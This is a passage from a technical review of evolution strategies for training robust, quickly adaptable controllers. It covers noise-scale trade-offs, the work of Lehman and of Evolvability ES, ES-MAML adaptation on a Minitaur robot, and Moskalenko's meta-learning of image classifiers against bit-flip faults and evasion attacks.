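With s = 0.1, the typical error is 0.35 at σ = 0.2 and 0.07 at σ = 1. The true gradient in that example was 0.5, so the error at the smaller σ is about 70% of the true value. Averaging over n pairs divides the noise by √n, so 25 pairs at σ = 0.2 are about as good as one pair at σ = 1.

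Meta-training can make the problem worse, because adaptation brings the clones closer together. On the damaged plant, the clones that started at gains of 1.2 and 0.8 differed by only 0.11 in score after adapting, and the error in that difference was 0.14, so about one pair in five would show a difference with the wrong sign. At σ = 1 the scores differ by 0.56, and hardly any pair would. A larger σ reduces the error from noisy scores but not the number of directions to search.

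The price of a large σ is that training improves the blurred score F_σ instead of the score itself. A Taylor expansion shows the difference:

F(θ + σg) = F(θ) + σ g·∇F(θ) + (σ²/2) gᵀ∇²F(θ)g + …

The linear term averages to zero over g, which leaves

F_σ(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) tr ∇²F(θ).

The trace, tr, is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each parameter. It is negative at a smooth peak, and strongly negative if the peak is narrow. For example, suppose a narrow peak has a score of 10 and a trace of −1,000, and a broad one has a score of 9 and a trace of −10. At σ = 0.02 their blurred scores are 9.8 and about 9.0, so the narrow peak is still better. At σ = 0.1 they are 5.0 and 8.95, so the broad peak is better. Blurring moves the optimum only if the curvature varies with the parameters. In the one-gain example the curvature is constant, so the blur lowers the score by b²σ² at every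 gain and the best gain stays the same.

A large σ can also make a clone fail outright. For example, if the gain is k = 1.5 on the healthy plant, where b = 1, then σ = 1 gives a mirrored pair with gains of 2.5 and 0.5. The first multiplies the error by −1.5 at every step, so the loop diverges and an error of 1 grows to about 58 in ten steps. If the score is minus the squared error after those ten steps, this clone scores about −3,300 and its partner almost 0. The estimated slope is then about −1,700, which has the right sign but is far too steep, since the true slope at 1.5 is −0.00004. Salimans and colleagues limit the effect of outliers like this by replacing scores with their ranks.

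When g follows the normal distribution, about 38% of the clones around k = 1.5 are unstable at σ = 1, and about 0.6% at σ = 0.2. In a simulator, these failures are useful because they show where the stability limit is. On a real machine, even the 0.6% rate matters, because it gives about a 12% chance that at least one of 20 trials diverges.

### What Lehman and colleagues found

The blur means that ES moves towards parameters whose neighbours also score well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this matters in practice by comparing ES with the finite-difference method, which estimates a slope from tiny changes to the parameters and so improves a single point instead of a cloud of points. The first tests used artificial landscapes with two parameters, where the whole search is visible.

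| Landscape | Small σ | Medium σ | Large σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hill with a zero-score hole at the top | Settles at the edge of the hole (0.002) | Keeps most of the cloud out of the hole (0.04) | Centres the cloud on the hole (0.16) |
| A rising path that narrows | Follows the path further as σ falls | | Stops early (0.12) |
| A slope with small peaks on the way up | Sticks at the first peak (0.002) | Hops between peaks, sticks at the last (0.048) | Reaches the top (0.16) |
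| A slope with a flat zero-score gap | Cannot cross | | Crosses (0.18) |

At small σ, ES behaved much like finite differences. The hill with the hole shows the risk of a large σ most clearly. The cloud of perturbed parameters scored well as a whole, but its centre, the controller a designer would deploy, lay at the lowest point. On the landscape with the gap, finite differences could also get across with enough momentum, a common addition that keeps the search moving in its recent direction. But when nothing lay beyond the gap, momentum still carried the search into it, while ES with a large σ stayed where the scores were high.

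Lehman and colleagues then trained controllers with about 167,000 weights each for a simulated humanoid. They used ES at σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. The genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring individuals and mutates them, but does not directly select for robustness. It needed a much smaller mutation scale, 0.00224, because larger mutations rarely preserved a working gait.

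The experiment used ten separately trained controllers from each method, all scoring about 6,000. Each controller was scored over 1,000 trials, then copied 1,000 times with perturbed parameters, and every copy was run 100 times. Robustness was measured as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original. ES controllers were significantly more robust to noise of 0.02 than those trained with the genetic algorithm or TRPO. They were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's controllers were under that algorithm's own, smaller noise. TRPO came second, although it never perturbs parameters at random.

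This is good evidence that ES finds a different kind of solution, but weaker evidence about how to choose σ. The humanoid experiment used only one value of σ for ES, taken from Salimans and colleagues, who had chosen it for performance. The test noise was also the same as the training noise, which favours ES. A fixed amount of noise disturbs a network less when its weights are large, and the measure does not correct for this. The ES controllers took a million episodes each, and TRPO needed less simulation than either of the other methods.

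*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the ES estimate approaches a finite-difference estimate as the number of clones grows. The finite differences in that proof use the same random perturbations as ES, at the same σ, and differ from ES only by subtracting the unperturbed score. Lehman and colleagues instead compared ES with finite differences that use tiny perturbations, so their claim that the two methods differ is compatible with this result.

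### Does tolerance of parameter noise carry over?

A controller that tolerates changes to its weights may not tolerate changes to its measurements. Suppose two sensors both measure x and the command is u = −(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂). The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (10.5, −9.5) both give a total gain of 1. While both sensors work, the two controllers behave identically and respond identically to parameter noise, because only the sum of the weights matters. ES therefore does not favor either one at any σ.

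If the first sensor fails and reads zero on the healthy plant, the first controller still has a gain of 0.5 and halves the error at each step. The second has a gain of −9.5 and multiplies the error by 10.5. An attacker who can change each reading by ε can shift the first controller's command by ε and the second's by 20ε. The training score has to include faulty or manipulated sensors to distinguish between the two controllers.

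Parameter perturbations are more firmly linked to changes in the controller's commands, or actions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon. Under smoothness assumptions, if the score stays nearly the same within a small radius around the parameters, it also stays nearly the same when the actions change slightly. The range of action changes covered is roughly the radius times the sensitivity of the actions to the parameters. This robustness might help with an actuator that is slightly off. It would help with a manipulated sensor only if the controller did not amplify the false reading too much, and the two controllers above differ by a factor of 20 in how much they amplify such readings.

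Lehman and colleagues suggested that parameter-robust policies might also tolerate other kinds of noise, but left the question open. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports tests of ES on three simulated walking robots with noise added to their actions. ES could train with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and sometimes did better with it. ES performed significantly worse on all three robots with the much larger action noise that PPO, a policy-gradient method, normally uses.

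Even the advantage under parameter noise may not be general. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test that added increasing noise to the weights of the image-processing layers that all the game-playing agents had in common. There was no clear trend, but two policy-gradient methods, A2C and Impala, were relatively more robust than the rest, including the evolutionary methods, which might have been expected to hold up best. A possible reason is that random actions also smooth the search. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work which found that rewarding varied actions smooths the training landscape and leaves fewer local optima.

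For evasion attacks, the closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compares networks trained on attacked images and finds that the more robust ones tend to lie in flatter regions of weight space. But it measures the flatness of the loss on attacked images, so the comparison already includes the attacks. This fits the two-sensor example. Random noise in the weights is directly relevant to one kind of fault, small errors in the memory that stores them, though the size and pattern of those errors may differ from the training noise.

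Perturbing the parameters in meta-training smooths the score after adaptation, so a large σ favours a starting point whose neighbours also adapt well. It does not directly make the adapted controller tolerant of parameter noise, because the parameters are not perturbed again before the final score.

### Clones that behave differently

Ordinary ES favours parameters whose clones all do the job. For later adaptation, it might be more useful if the clones did different things, so that the machine could try several and keep the best. Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, trained controllers for this directly. The designer chooses a description B of behaviour, such as the robot's final position, and one version of the method maximises its variance over the clones:

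J(θ) = Σⱼ E[(Bⱼ(θ + σg) − μⱼ)²],

where μⱼ is the average of the j-th component of B. A second version maximises entropy, which rewards an even spread of behaviours. Both need only the episodes that ordinary ES would run anyway, without ES-MAML's extra adaptation episodes.

The experiments used σ = 0.02 and 10,000 clones per update. On HalfCheetah, with 74,246 weights, about half of the clones ran left and the other half ran right. On the Ant, the clones set off in nearly every direction and ended in a ring around the start. This variety slowed the clones somewhat. They covered 92.1% (variance) and 93.9% (entropy) of the distance that ordinary ES achieved on HalfCheetah, and 85.4% and 83.2% on the Ant.

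Gajewski and colleagues also compared their method with policy-gradient MAML on HalfCheetah. To adapt to a given running direction, their controller tried 40 random perturbations and kept the best, while MAML took a gradient step. Over 12 training runs, the entropy version of their method went significantly further than MAML, and the variance version did about equally well. Randomly perturbing MAML's starting parameters produced much less varied behaviour, and the perturbed copies mostly stayed closer to the starting position. MAML prepares its parameters for a step along the gradient, so a random change of the same size need not have any useful effect.

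The training σ and the size of run-time perturbations are closely linked. If the different behaviours typically lie at a distance corresponding to σ = 0.02, a search with much smaller steps may miss them. The simulations were deterministic, so one score was enough to identify a good clone, but this may not be true on a real robot.

A ring of directions suits a robot that receives a new goal, but a robot with a broken leg must reach the same goal by other means. Katona, Franks and Walker (2021), in *Quality Evolvability ES*, point out that the original method works only when varied behaviour and good performance go together. In a maze open on one side, for example, robots can reach many different places by wandering outside without learning to navigate. Their version therefore ranks clones on performance and variety together, and on simulated walking tasks it could learn faster than ES that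 pursued performance alone. They also mention other ways to describe behaviour, including how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Rewarding variety in that measure would encourage different gaits, which seems closer to what a damaged robot needs.

One centre may also be too few, as in Pan and colleagues' example of two plants that no single gain could stabilise. Gajewski and colleagues tried a cloud with two centres on the Ant. The centres specialised in different directions, but together they did not cover a significantly larger area than a single centre had.

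### A separate noise scale for each parameter

A single σ treats all parameters alike, although some weights probably need precise values and others hardly matter. The 2018 method in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies* trains a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every parameter. The gradient for the standard deviation is

∇_σ J = E[F · ((θ − μ)² − σ²) / σ³],

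where θ is the value a clone received. If clones more than one standard deviation away from the mean tend to score better, σ grows. If the clones near the mean do better, it shrinks.

Learning σ can defeat the purpose of perturbing the parameters. In the one-gain example without adaptation, the gradient with respect to σ is −2b²σ, which is always negative, so training would shrink the noise to nothing. Lehman and colleagues likewise warn that a population can look perfectly robust if it only ever faces trivial perturbations. Fixing σ prevents this. In the 2018 method, some noise remains useful because it also drives exploration during adaptation. The method draws 20 or 40 noisy controllers, collects an episode from each, and starts adapting from the controllers' average. DDPG, a policy-gradient method that can learn from episodes that other controllers recorded, then performs the adaptation.

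On one comparison task, learned noise scales gave a higher final score and steadier training than a fixed scale, but the evidence is a single set of learning curves. With 64 parallel workers, the full method learned faster and scored higher than MAML at matching a target speed on HalfCheetah, but it did less well on the Ant direction task. The two methods also use different inner loops, so these comparisons do not show how much the learned noise contributed.

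### Bounded noise for refining robot policies

Normal noise has no upper limit, so even a small σ occasionally produces a clone far from its parent. Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, replaced it with noise from a triangular distribution, which is most likely to be near zero and can never exceed a set width. They first trained a simulated robot arm with PPO until it was reasonably competent, and then improved the policy with ES. The scale started between 0.0125 and 0.03, depending on the task, and shrank by 1% per update down to a floor of 0.001. All methods had the same total number of simulation steps, and each ran with nine random seeds. The average success rates were:

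| Task | PPO only | PPO, then normal noise | PPO, then triangular noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 75.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| Open a drawer | 67.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Insert a peg | 53.8% | 57.8% | 72.3% |

Triangular noise also made the results more consistent. On the drawer task, the standard deviation between runs fell from 33.2 percentage points with normal noise to 1.9 with triangular noise. Across all tasks, the average over the middle half of the runs was 67.2% for PPO, 73.7% with normal noise and 85.0% with triangular noise.

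It is less clear that the bound was responsible. Hirschowitz and Ramos set the half-width of the triangle equal to σ, which gives it a standard deviation of σ/√6, or about 0.41σ. The normal noise was therefore almost two and a half times as wide for the same nominal σ. They also acknowledge tuning the settings for the triangular noise, which they report reduced the variance of the update estimate by 83.1% on average. But they ranked the scores, which fixes their spread, and divided by the nominal σ in both cases. Under those conditions, narrowing the noise by a factor of √6 would by itself reduce the variance by about 83.3%. A fair test would compare the triangle to normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.41σ.

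A hard limit could still be useful when the trials run on a physical machine. Triangular noise with a half-width of 0.2 keeps a gain of 1.5 between 1.3 and 1.7, so no trial on the healthy plant diverges. The guarantee is weaker in a network because the limit applies to each weight separately, and thousands of small changes can still add up to a large change in the command.

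## A walking robot with a weak battery and an added load

In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied ES-MAML, which had been tested in simulation, to a physical robot. They trained a walking controller in simulation, then gave the real robot a weaker power supply, a load on one side or slippery feet, and let it adapt in 50 short runs. These disturbances changed the robot and its contact with the ground but not its goal, unlike most of the 2019 experiments, which changed the task.

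The robot was a Minitaur, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics with two motors on each leg. Its controller receives the body's roll and pitch (sideways and forward tilt), the eight motor angles, and a clock signal that marks the phase of the stride. It outputs how far each leg should swing and extend. If the clock signal is a sine and a cosine, the controller has 12 inputs and 8 outputs, so a linear controller needs only 96 weights. Song and Yang (2020), in *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics*, report that their policies have fewer than 130 parameters.

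The reward at each time step is

r(t) = min(v, v_max) dt − 0.005 Σᵢ τᵢωᵢ dt,

where v is the forward speed and τᵢ and ωᵢ are the torque and angular velocity of motor i. The first term pays for distance, but only up to a speed limit that rises from 0 to 1.3 m/s over the first 0.6 seconds. The second charges for energy, at a rate where 200 joules cost as much as one metre earns. An episode lasts 500 steps, or 3 seconds, so the robot can earn at most about 3.5 for distance.

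### What the simulator varied

For each simulated disturbance, Song and colleagues drew the robot's physical properties at random from these ranges:

| Property | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the body | 75% | 150% |
| Mass of the legs | 75% | 150% |
| Battery voltage | 14.8 V | 16.8 V |
| Motor strength | 70% | 100% |
| Motor damping | 0 | 0.02 |
| Friction at the feet | 0.75 | 1.5 |
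| Delay in the control loop | 0 s | 0.05 s |

They also added random noise to the observations and varied the robot's starting state, so that meta-training would prepare the controller to adapt from unreliable scores. The simulator ended an episode early if the centre of the body sank below 13 cm or the robot tipped too far. The outer loop used the mirrored pairs of clones described earlier, but the adaptation operator was new.

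### Batch hill climbing

The new operator works as follows.

1. Start from the stored parameters θ.
2. Make P copies and add a different random change to each, giving θ + αg₁ to θ + αg_P. The factor α sets the size of the changes.
3. Run each copy for one episode under the disturbance.
4. Compare the scores of the copies and the current parameters, and keep the best.
5. Repeat from step 2, starting from the winner, until Q rounds are complete.

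On the robot, Q was 5 and P was 10, which accounts for all 50 episodes. None were left to re-run the current parameters, so a winner presumably keeps its old score in the next round, including any part due to luck.

Sequential hill climbing, the version from 2019, tries one new candidate at a time. A third rule, averaging, also tries one candidate per round but runs it P times and uses the mean score. In their conference slides, Song and colleagues say averaging can fail on a robot because a motor may overheat during the tests, making later runs score worse than earlier ones, or because the robot may fall. Suppose a gait scores 2.2 in nine runs and 0.2 in a tenth, where the robot trips. Its mean is 2.0, so averaging rejects it if the current gait scores 2.1. In a batch of ten candidates, a fall lowers only one candidate's score, and the other nine can still be chosen.

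A simple model shows what each rule gives up. Assume that the score is locally a straight slope, so a random change is as likely to help as to hurt, and let the typical change in score be 1. These are the expected gains from ten episodes:

| Rule | Exact scores | Scores with a typical error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Averaging, one candidate run ten times | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Batch of ten | 1.5 | 0.5 |

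With noisy scores, the sequential figure assumes that the robot reruns its current parameters for every comparison. The averaging figure assumes that the robot knows the exact score of its current parameters, which favors averaging. Batches still beat averaging in both columns because they try ten candidates instead of one, but they do not clearly beat careful sequential climbing. The published tests of noise compare batches only with averaging, so they do not show whether batches are better than sequential climbing.

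Another weakness of the batch rule is that it judges each candidate by a single run, so a gait that is very fast nine times in ten but falls the other time will usually look excellent. Averaging over ten runs would probably expose the falls.

### What the noise guarantee covers

Song and colleagues prove that batch hill climbing can tolerate badly corrupted scores. In each round, up to W of the P scores may be too low by any amount, as when the robot falls. The remaining scores may be wrong in either direction by at most Λ. If the batch is large enough compared with W, then with high probability the average shortfall from the best possible score over Q rounds is at most

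c₁/√Q + c₂.

The first term shrinks as the search continues. The second remains, and its size depends on Λ and the step size. Measurement error hides the effect of steps that are too small, while the curvature of the score distorts the effect of steps that are too large.

The paper calls such errors adversarial, meaning that the proof makes no assumption about their pattern and holds even if somebody chose them to do the most harm. They are errors in the scores used for adaptation and have nothing to do with evasion attacks, since the theorem doesn't involve the controller's observations. The theorem also requires the large errors to be negative. One score that is far too high could mislead the search, because the rule would pick that candidate.

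The other assumptions are demanding. The score must be strongly concave, with a single smooth peak and no ridges or cliffs, which is unlikely for a walking robot that can trip. The proof also requires at least one reliable candidate in every round to point roughly uphill. With 96 weights, a random direction is typically about 84 degrees from uphill, so the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For 96 weights and five rounds, the formula gives a batch size with more than 2,000 digits, while the robot used ten. Song and colleagues acknowledge that much smaller batches worked in practice. The evidence for batches of ten is experimental, and the theorem mainly explains why a few falls need not ruin the search.

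### Results in simulation

Song and colleagues tested the controllers on new combinations of physical properties and doubled the episode length to 1,000 steps. In the longer episodes, the robot tended to fail soon after step 500 because training had overfitted to the 3-second limit. In other cases it veered to one side. Fifty adaptation episodes corrected both problems, so some of the measured gain came from repairing a side effect of training rather than from adapting to a changed robot.

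One test drew the robot's properties from the whole training range, and a harder one drew them only from its extremes. Controllers trained with ES-MAML scored much lower in the harder test before adapting, but reached about the same level in both tests afterwards. In the easier test they beat a fixed controller trained with ES on the same random variations. Policy-gradient MAML used the same 50 episodes, split between two gradient steps, but did not improve in either test. The best policy-gradient controller was a fixed one trained by domain randomisation.

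To compare batches with averaging, Song and colleagues pushed the simulated robot with random forces until its scores varied about as much as the real robot's. When P was above 5, batches gave larger gains from adaptation but about the same final scores, so the scores before adaptation must have been lower. Batches therefore improved recovery in this test but worsened absorption, which would be a disadvantage for a robot that has to keep working before it can adapt. On a noisy version of the simple task of steering a point to a goal, batches reached significantly better final scores than averaging.

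### The two trials on the robot

In the first trial, Song and colleagues lowered the supply voltage from 16.8 V to 10 V and fixed a 500 g mass, about 8% of the robot's weight, to its right side. The voltage was far below the training range, and training had varied the body's total mass but not how that mass was distributed. At first, the robot tilted and turned to the right. They report that it had straightened its posture after 30 episodes, and that after 50 episodes, or 150 seconds of data, it balanced fully and walked further. The total reward per episode doubled.

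In the second trial, the robot had tennis balls in place of its rubber feet. It slipped constantly, and its path varied greatly from run to run. After another 50 episodes of adaptation, it walked significantly further forward and followed a more stable path.

The fixed controller trained with ES performed about as well as the ES-MAML controller before adaptation, and clearly worse than it after adaptation. Policy-gradient MAML also started at a similar level, but two gradient steps of 25 episodes each did not improve its performance with the weak battery and made it worse on tennis balls. Song and colleagues had tuned its settings with a grid search, so poor tuning does not obviously explain these results. They suspect that noisy gradient estimates were the cause, and suggest that the method works better for changes in reward than for changes in dynamics.

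These results are encouraging, but they come from two disturbances on one type of robot. Song and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated each adaptation or how many runs went into their error bars, which show one standard deviation. The doubling is relative to the disturbed robot's starting score, so we cannot tell from it how close the robot came to its undisturbed performance. The fixed baseline is also limited, because the fixed controller on the robot came from ES, while policy gradients had produced a very strong fixed controller in simulation.

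A more informative baseline would have given the fixed controller the same 50 episodes of hill climbing. Without it, the trials do not show how much of the benefit came from meta-training and how much from searching on the robot.

### Fifty episodes on a machine that must not fall

Song and Yang compare the 50 real episodes with about 90,000 simulated ones for training from scratch on an easier task without noise. The comparison leaves out the episodes used in meta-training, so it shows a saving only in episodes on hardware. If each of the 300 parallel workers adapted one clone for 50 episodes and then scored it in one more, a single outer update would take 15,300 episodes, and six updates would exceed 90,000.

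The 150 seconds include only the time spent walking. At the top rewarded speed, the robot covers about 3.5 metres per episode, so it would soon leave a laboratory's tracking area unless someone carried it back. If carrying it back and restarting it takes 20 seconds, 50 resets add almost 17 minutes. Song and colleagues do not say who reset the robot.

The score also came from outside the robot, from a motion-capture system that measured its progress by tracking markers on its body, because the robot's own sensors recorded only tilt, rotation and motor angles. A cable connected the robot to a workstation that ran the control loop 166 times per second. A robot in the field would have to estimate its own speed, and errors in that estimate would directly affect its choice of gait. For example, if its feet slipped, it might overestimate its speed from the motor angles.

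The robot performs unevenly during adaptation because each new candidate is an untested gait. If 2% of episodes end in a fall, the chance of at least one fall in 50 episodes is about 64%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a fall rate of about 1 in 5,000 episodes. The simulator can stop an episode when the body drops too low, but stopping a real robot at that point doesn't prevent the drop. Falls are tolerable for a small, low robot in a laboratory, but much less so for a heavy robot or a drone.

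In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier adaptation methods for four-legged robots implicitly relied on the stability of those robots. They trained a humanoid 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, using a robot arm in place of a human helper. The arm held the humanoid by elastic ropes, measured the forces on it, detected failures and lifted it back into position. A treadmill kept the humanoid within reach, and the treadmill's speed, which followed the humanoid's walking speed, supplied the reward. With 20 minutes of training, the humanoid doubled its walking speed. Their method uses policy gradients, but ES-MAML would have the same practical needs.

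Such support can distort what the robot learns. When Hu and colleagues kept the supporting arm high, rewards rose quickly because the humanoid was relying on it, but they collapsed when the team lowered the arm for the test. Lowering it gradually gave better results. A safety harness therefore changes the disturbance the controller adapts to, and a gait that works in the harness needs another test without it.

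### Searching fewer numbers

A robot can adapt in fewer trials when it has fewer values to search for. In *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2020) also used a Minitaur, and adapted it in 15 episodes, or 75 seconds. Their controller is a network with two hidden layers and two extra inputs that select among styles of walking. On the robot, the network's weights stay fixed, and the robot searches only for the best values of those two inputs.

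Training closely resembles ES-MAML. It alternates between searching for good input values in five simulated environments, with at most 25 episodes in each, and improving the network's weights by comparing perturbed copies. The input values stay fixed for 30 weight updates, so those updates need at most 125 search episodes in total. ES-MAML instead adapts every perturbed copy separately in every update.

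Yu and colleagues weakened the two motors of the front right leg by reducing one of their control gains by 60%, which was outside the training range. The adapted robot dragged the leg forward and stayed upright, whereas the robot with a fixed controller relied on the leg and lost its balance. On a slope of about 10 degrees, the adapted robot climbed to the top and the one with the fixed controller fell backwards. Both controllers had trained only on flat ground. For the robot trials, they chose the best of five trained controllers for each method and ran the adapted version three times to measure its final performance.

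They also tested whether practising adaptation during training helps. In simulation, they reduced the search during training from 25 episodes to a single random try, but still allowed 15 episodes at test time. The average score fell from 2.95 to 2.36 within the training range, and from 1.95 to 1.51 outside it. This suggests that, at least for this method, meta-training improves performance beyond what the search achieves alone. The ES-MAML trials lack this kind of comparison.

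The two studies don't show which method is better on the robot. Yu and colleagues trained with voltages from 10 V to 18 V, so the weak supply in the ES-MAML trial, which was far outside that trial's training range, would have been at the edge of theirs. A search over two inputs can find only the gaits that the trained controller produces when those inputs vary, while changing all the weights allows more gaits. Both methods need conditions to stay roughly constant during the search. Yu and colleagues point out that a robot walking from a slippery surface onto a rough one would need a new strategy when the surface changes.

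### Shoes instead of tennis balls

More recently, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, also changed a robot's feet, but used gradients instead of perturbed clones to adapt its controller. They put shoes on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose controller had trained barefoot. They froze that controller, which has about 190,000 parameters, and trained an add-on with about 5,600. This method has two protections that random perturbation of all the weights lacks. The add-on initially changes nothing, so the first trial is no worse than with the existing controller, and its effect on the network's internal signals has a fixed limit.

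The controller had 30,000 time steps to adapt, which is ten minutes at the robot's 50 steps per second and four times the data of the tennis-ball trial. In simulation, flat shoes cut the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67.0% of its barefoot value, and adaptation raised it to 93.5% on average over six training runs. With four more unusual kinds of footwear, including skates, adaptation cut the fall rate from 55.4% to 6.3%. The hardware test covered only one commanded speed, 0.30 m/s backward. In shoes, the robot reached 0.10 m/s before adaptation and 0.25 m/s after.

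Tsuruhara and colleagues also reduce the need to carry the robot back. Their system samples target points inside a marked rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards them, so it tends to stay in the available space. This does not prevent falls, and it requires measuring the robot's position. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) showed in *LocoFormer*, with a locked knee and an added mass, that a controller can adapt without scored trials by using its own recent measurements as it walks.

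## One training objective for faults, evasion attacks and task changes

The ES-MAML experiments and the Minitaur trials each dealt mainly with one kind of disturbance. Moskalenko (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System*, combined faults, evasion attacks and task changes in a single training objective, but tested it on a ResNet-18 image classifier, not a controller. The faults were flipped bits in the network's weights, not motor or sensor failures, and Moskalenko leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

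Protection against one kind of disturbance may interfere with protection against another, and Moskalenko found few studies that had checked for this. The same concern applies to controllers. If one set of starting parameters can serve for faults, evasion attacks and task changes, a designer needs only one round of meta-training.

### Small networks beside a frozen one

Moskalenko froze the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and added small trainable networks called tuners (or adapters) in parallel with the frozen blocks of layers. The tuners compute a correction to the block's usual output, and a scaling factor for each channel balances the two. Each tuner has two convolutional layers, with half as many channels between them as in the block.

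Each branch has three of these small networks in sequence. Two are meta-tuners, which stay fixed after meta-training. The third, the tuner, adapts after a disturbance, and meta-training also sets its starting values.

Tuners take little computation to adapt, and they reduce the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Their adaptation is also easy to undo. Just as the controller in the one-gain example had to return to its stored starting gain before the next fault, a program here can reload the original tuner. Reloading does not repair a flipped bit in the frozen weights, which the tuner can only compensate for.

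### The resilience indicator

The outer loop maximises the resilience indicator

R = (1/(P₀T)) Σ P_t, summed over t = 1 to T,

where P₀ is the accuracy before the disturbance, P_t the accuracy at adaptation step t, and T the number of steps. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 90% and a fault strikes. Over four adaptation steps its accuracy is 72%, 81%, 85.5% and 90%. Divided by 90%, these are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, so R is their average, 0.91.

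A network that drops only to 82.1% and never improves also has an R of 0.91. R therefore does not distinguish absorption from recovery unless the accuracy before adaptation is also reported. R also does not account for the network's original accuracy. A network that falls from 90% to 80% and stays there scores 0.89, while one that falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, even though its accuracy is lower both before and after the drop.

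Moskalenko uses an evolution strategy in the outer loop because accuracy is a count of correct answers, so it changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. R penalises poor performance during adaptation, which is an advantage over ES-MAML, where only the score after adaptation counts. This would matter for a machine that must not fall while it adapts.

Applying R to a controller would require a score with a natural zero. If the score is 2 before the disturbance and 1 throughout adaptation, R is 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves an ES update unchanged but raises R to 0.999. In the one-gain example, the best score is 0, so R would involve dividing by zero.

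### One disturbance type per outer step

The evolutionary version uses the ES-MAML loop with a mirrored pair of clones. Each outer step draws one noise vector g and generates n samples of a single type of disturbance. Each clone adapts to every sample in T steps of gradient descent, and the difference between the clones' average values of R determines the update.

Only the outer loop uses clones. The inner loop uses ordinary backpropagation on labelled images, 16 for each of ten classes. It takes four images at a time, which gives T = 16 · 10 / 4 = 40 steps. The inner step size is 0.001 and the outer step size is 0.0001. Training ends after 300 outer steps, or earlier if R stops changing. The experiments section gives no value for σ or n.

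The printed formula for the gradient has an error. It reads

E[R(θ + σg) − R(θ − σg)] / (2σ),

without the factor g of the two-sided estimate. This is one number, while an update needs one for each parameter, and it averages to zero because g and −g are equally likely. It is probably a slip in the text and not in the program, but two of the group's 2024 papers repeat it, so anyone who implements the method from the text has to restore the factor.

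Moskalenko did not mix disturbance types within a step, arguing that attacking a network already damaged by a fault may be irrelevant. A fault and an attack can coincide in deployment, but none of the tests combined them.

The test disturbances differed from those in training:

| Disturbance | In meta-training | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Flipped bits in the 30% of weights with the largest gradients | Flipped bits in 10% to 60% of weights, chosen at random |
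| Evasion attacks | FGSM, up to level 3 | A search with CMA-ES, at levels 1, 3, 5 and 10 |
| Task changes | Ten random classes from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes | Ten classes that had not appeared in meta-training |

The attack level is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack, while CMA-ES needs only the network's outputs.

### The reported gains

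Moskalenko compared the evolutionary version with a gradient-based version that trains on the same disturbances but minimises the classification loss after adaptation. There were two simpler rivals with the same tuners. One trained only on the disturbance in question, and the other used conventional MAML, which practises learning new tasks but meets no faults or attacks. The values of R were:

| Test | Trained on that disturbance only | Conventional MAML | Gradient meta-training | ES meta-training |
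|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Fault rate 0.3 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Fault rate 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Fault rate 0.6 | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| Attack level 1 | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Attack level 3 | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Attack level 5 | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.954 |
| Attack level 10 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.919 |

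For task changes, R averaged 0.981 after gradient meta-training and 0.933 after ordinary training on the original task. That test used five sampled tasks and did not include the evolutionary version.

On average over the four levels, gradient meta-training beat specialised training by 5.0 points (hundredths of R) for faults and 4.9 for attacks. The evolutionary version added another 1.3 points for faults and 1.6 for attacks. The networks lost no accuracy on undisturbed images, partly because Moskalenko trained the tuners until they matched the original network. The original scored 92.5%, and all the versions with tuners scored between 92.5% and 93.1%.

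The network trained with a single objective outperformed each specialised network on the disturbance that network was trained for, which is encouraging given the worry that protections may conflict. However, the specialised networks had no meta-training. Comparison with a network meta-trained on faults alone would show whether combining the types helps, hurts or makes no difference, and Moskalenko acknowledges that the effect of using different types in the inner loop is unclear. MAML, which trains a network to learn new tasks, gave no better protection against faults and attacks than specialised training did, so the sampled faults and attacks seem to be necessary.

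The evolutionary version took 233 outer steps and the gradient version took 150, but each evolutionary step adapts two clones. With 40 inner steps per adaptation, and assuming the gradient version adapts one copy to each sample, the evolutionary version took 233 · 2 · 40 = 18,640 inner steps per sample, about three times the gradient version's 150 · 40 = 6,000.

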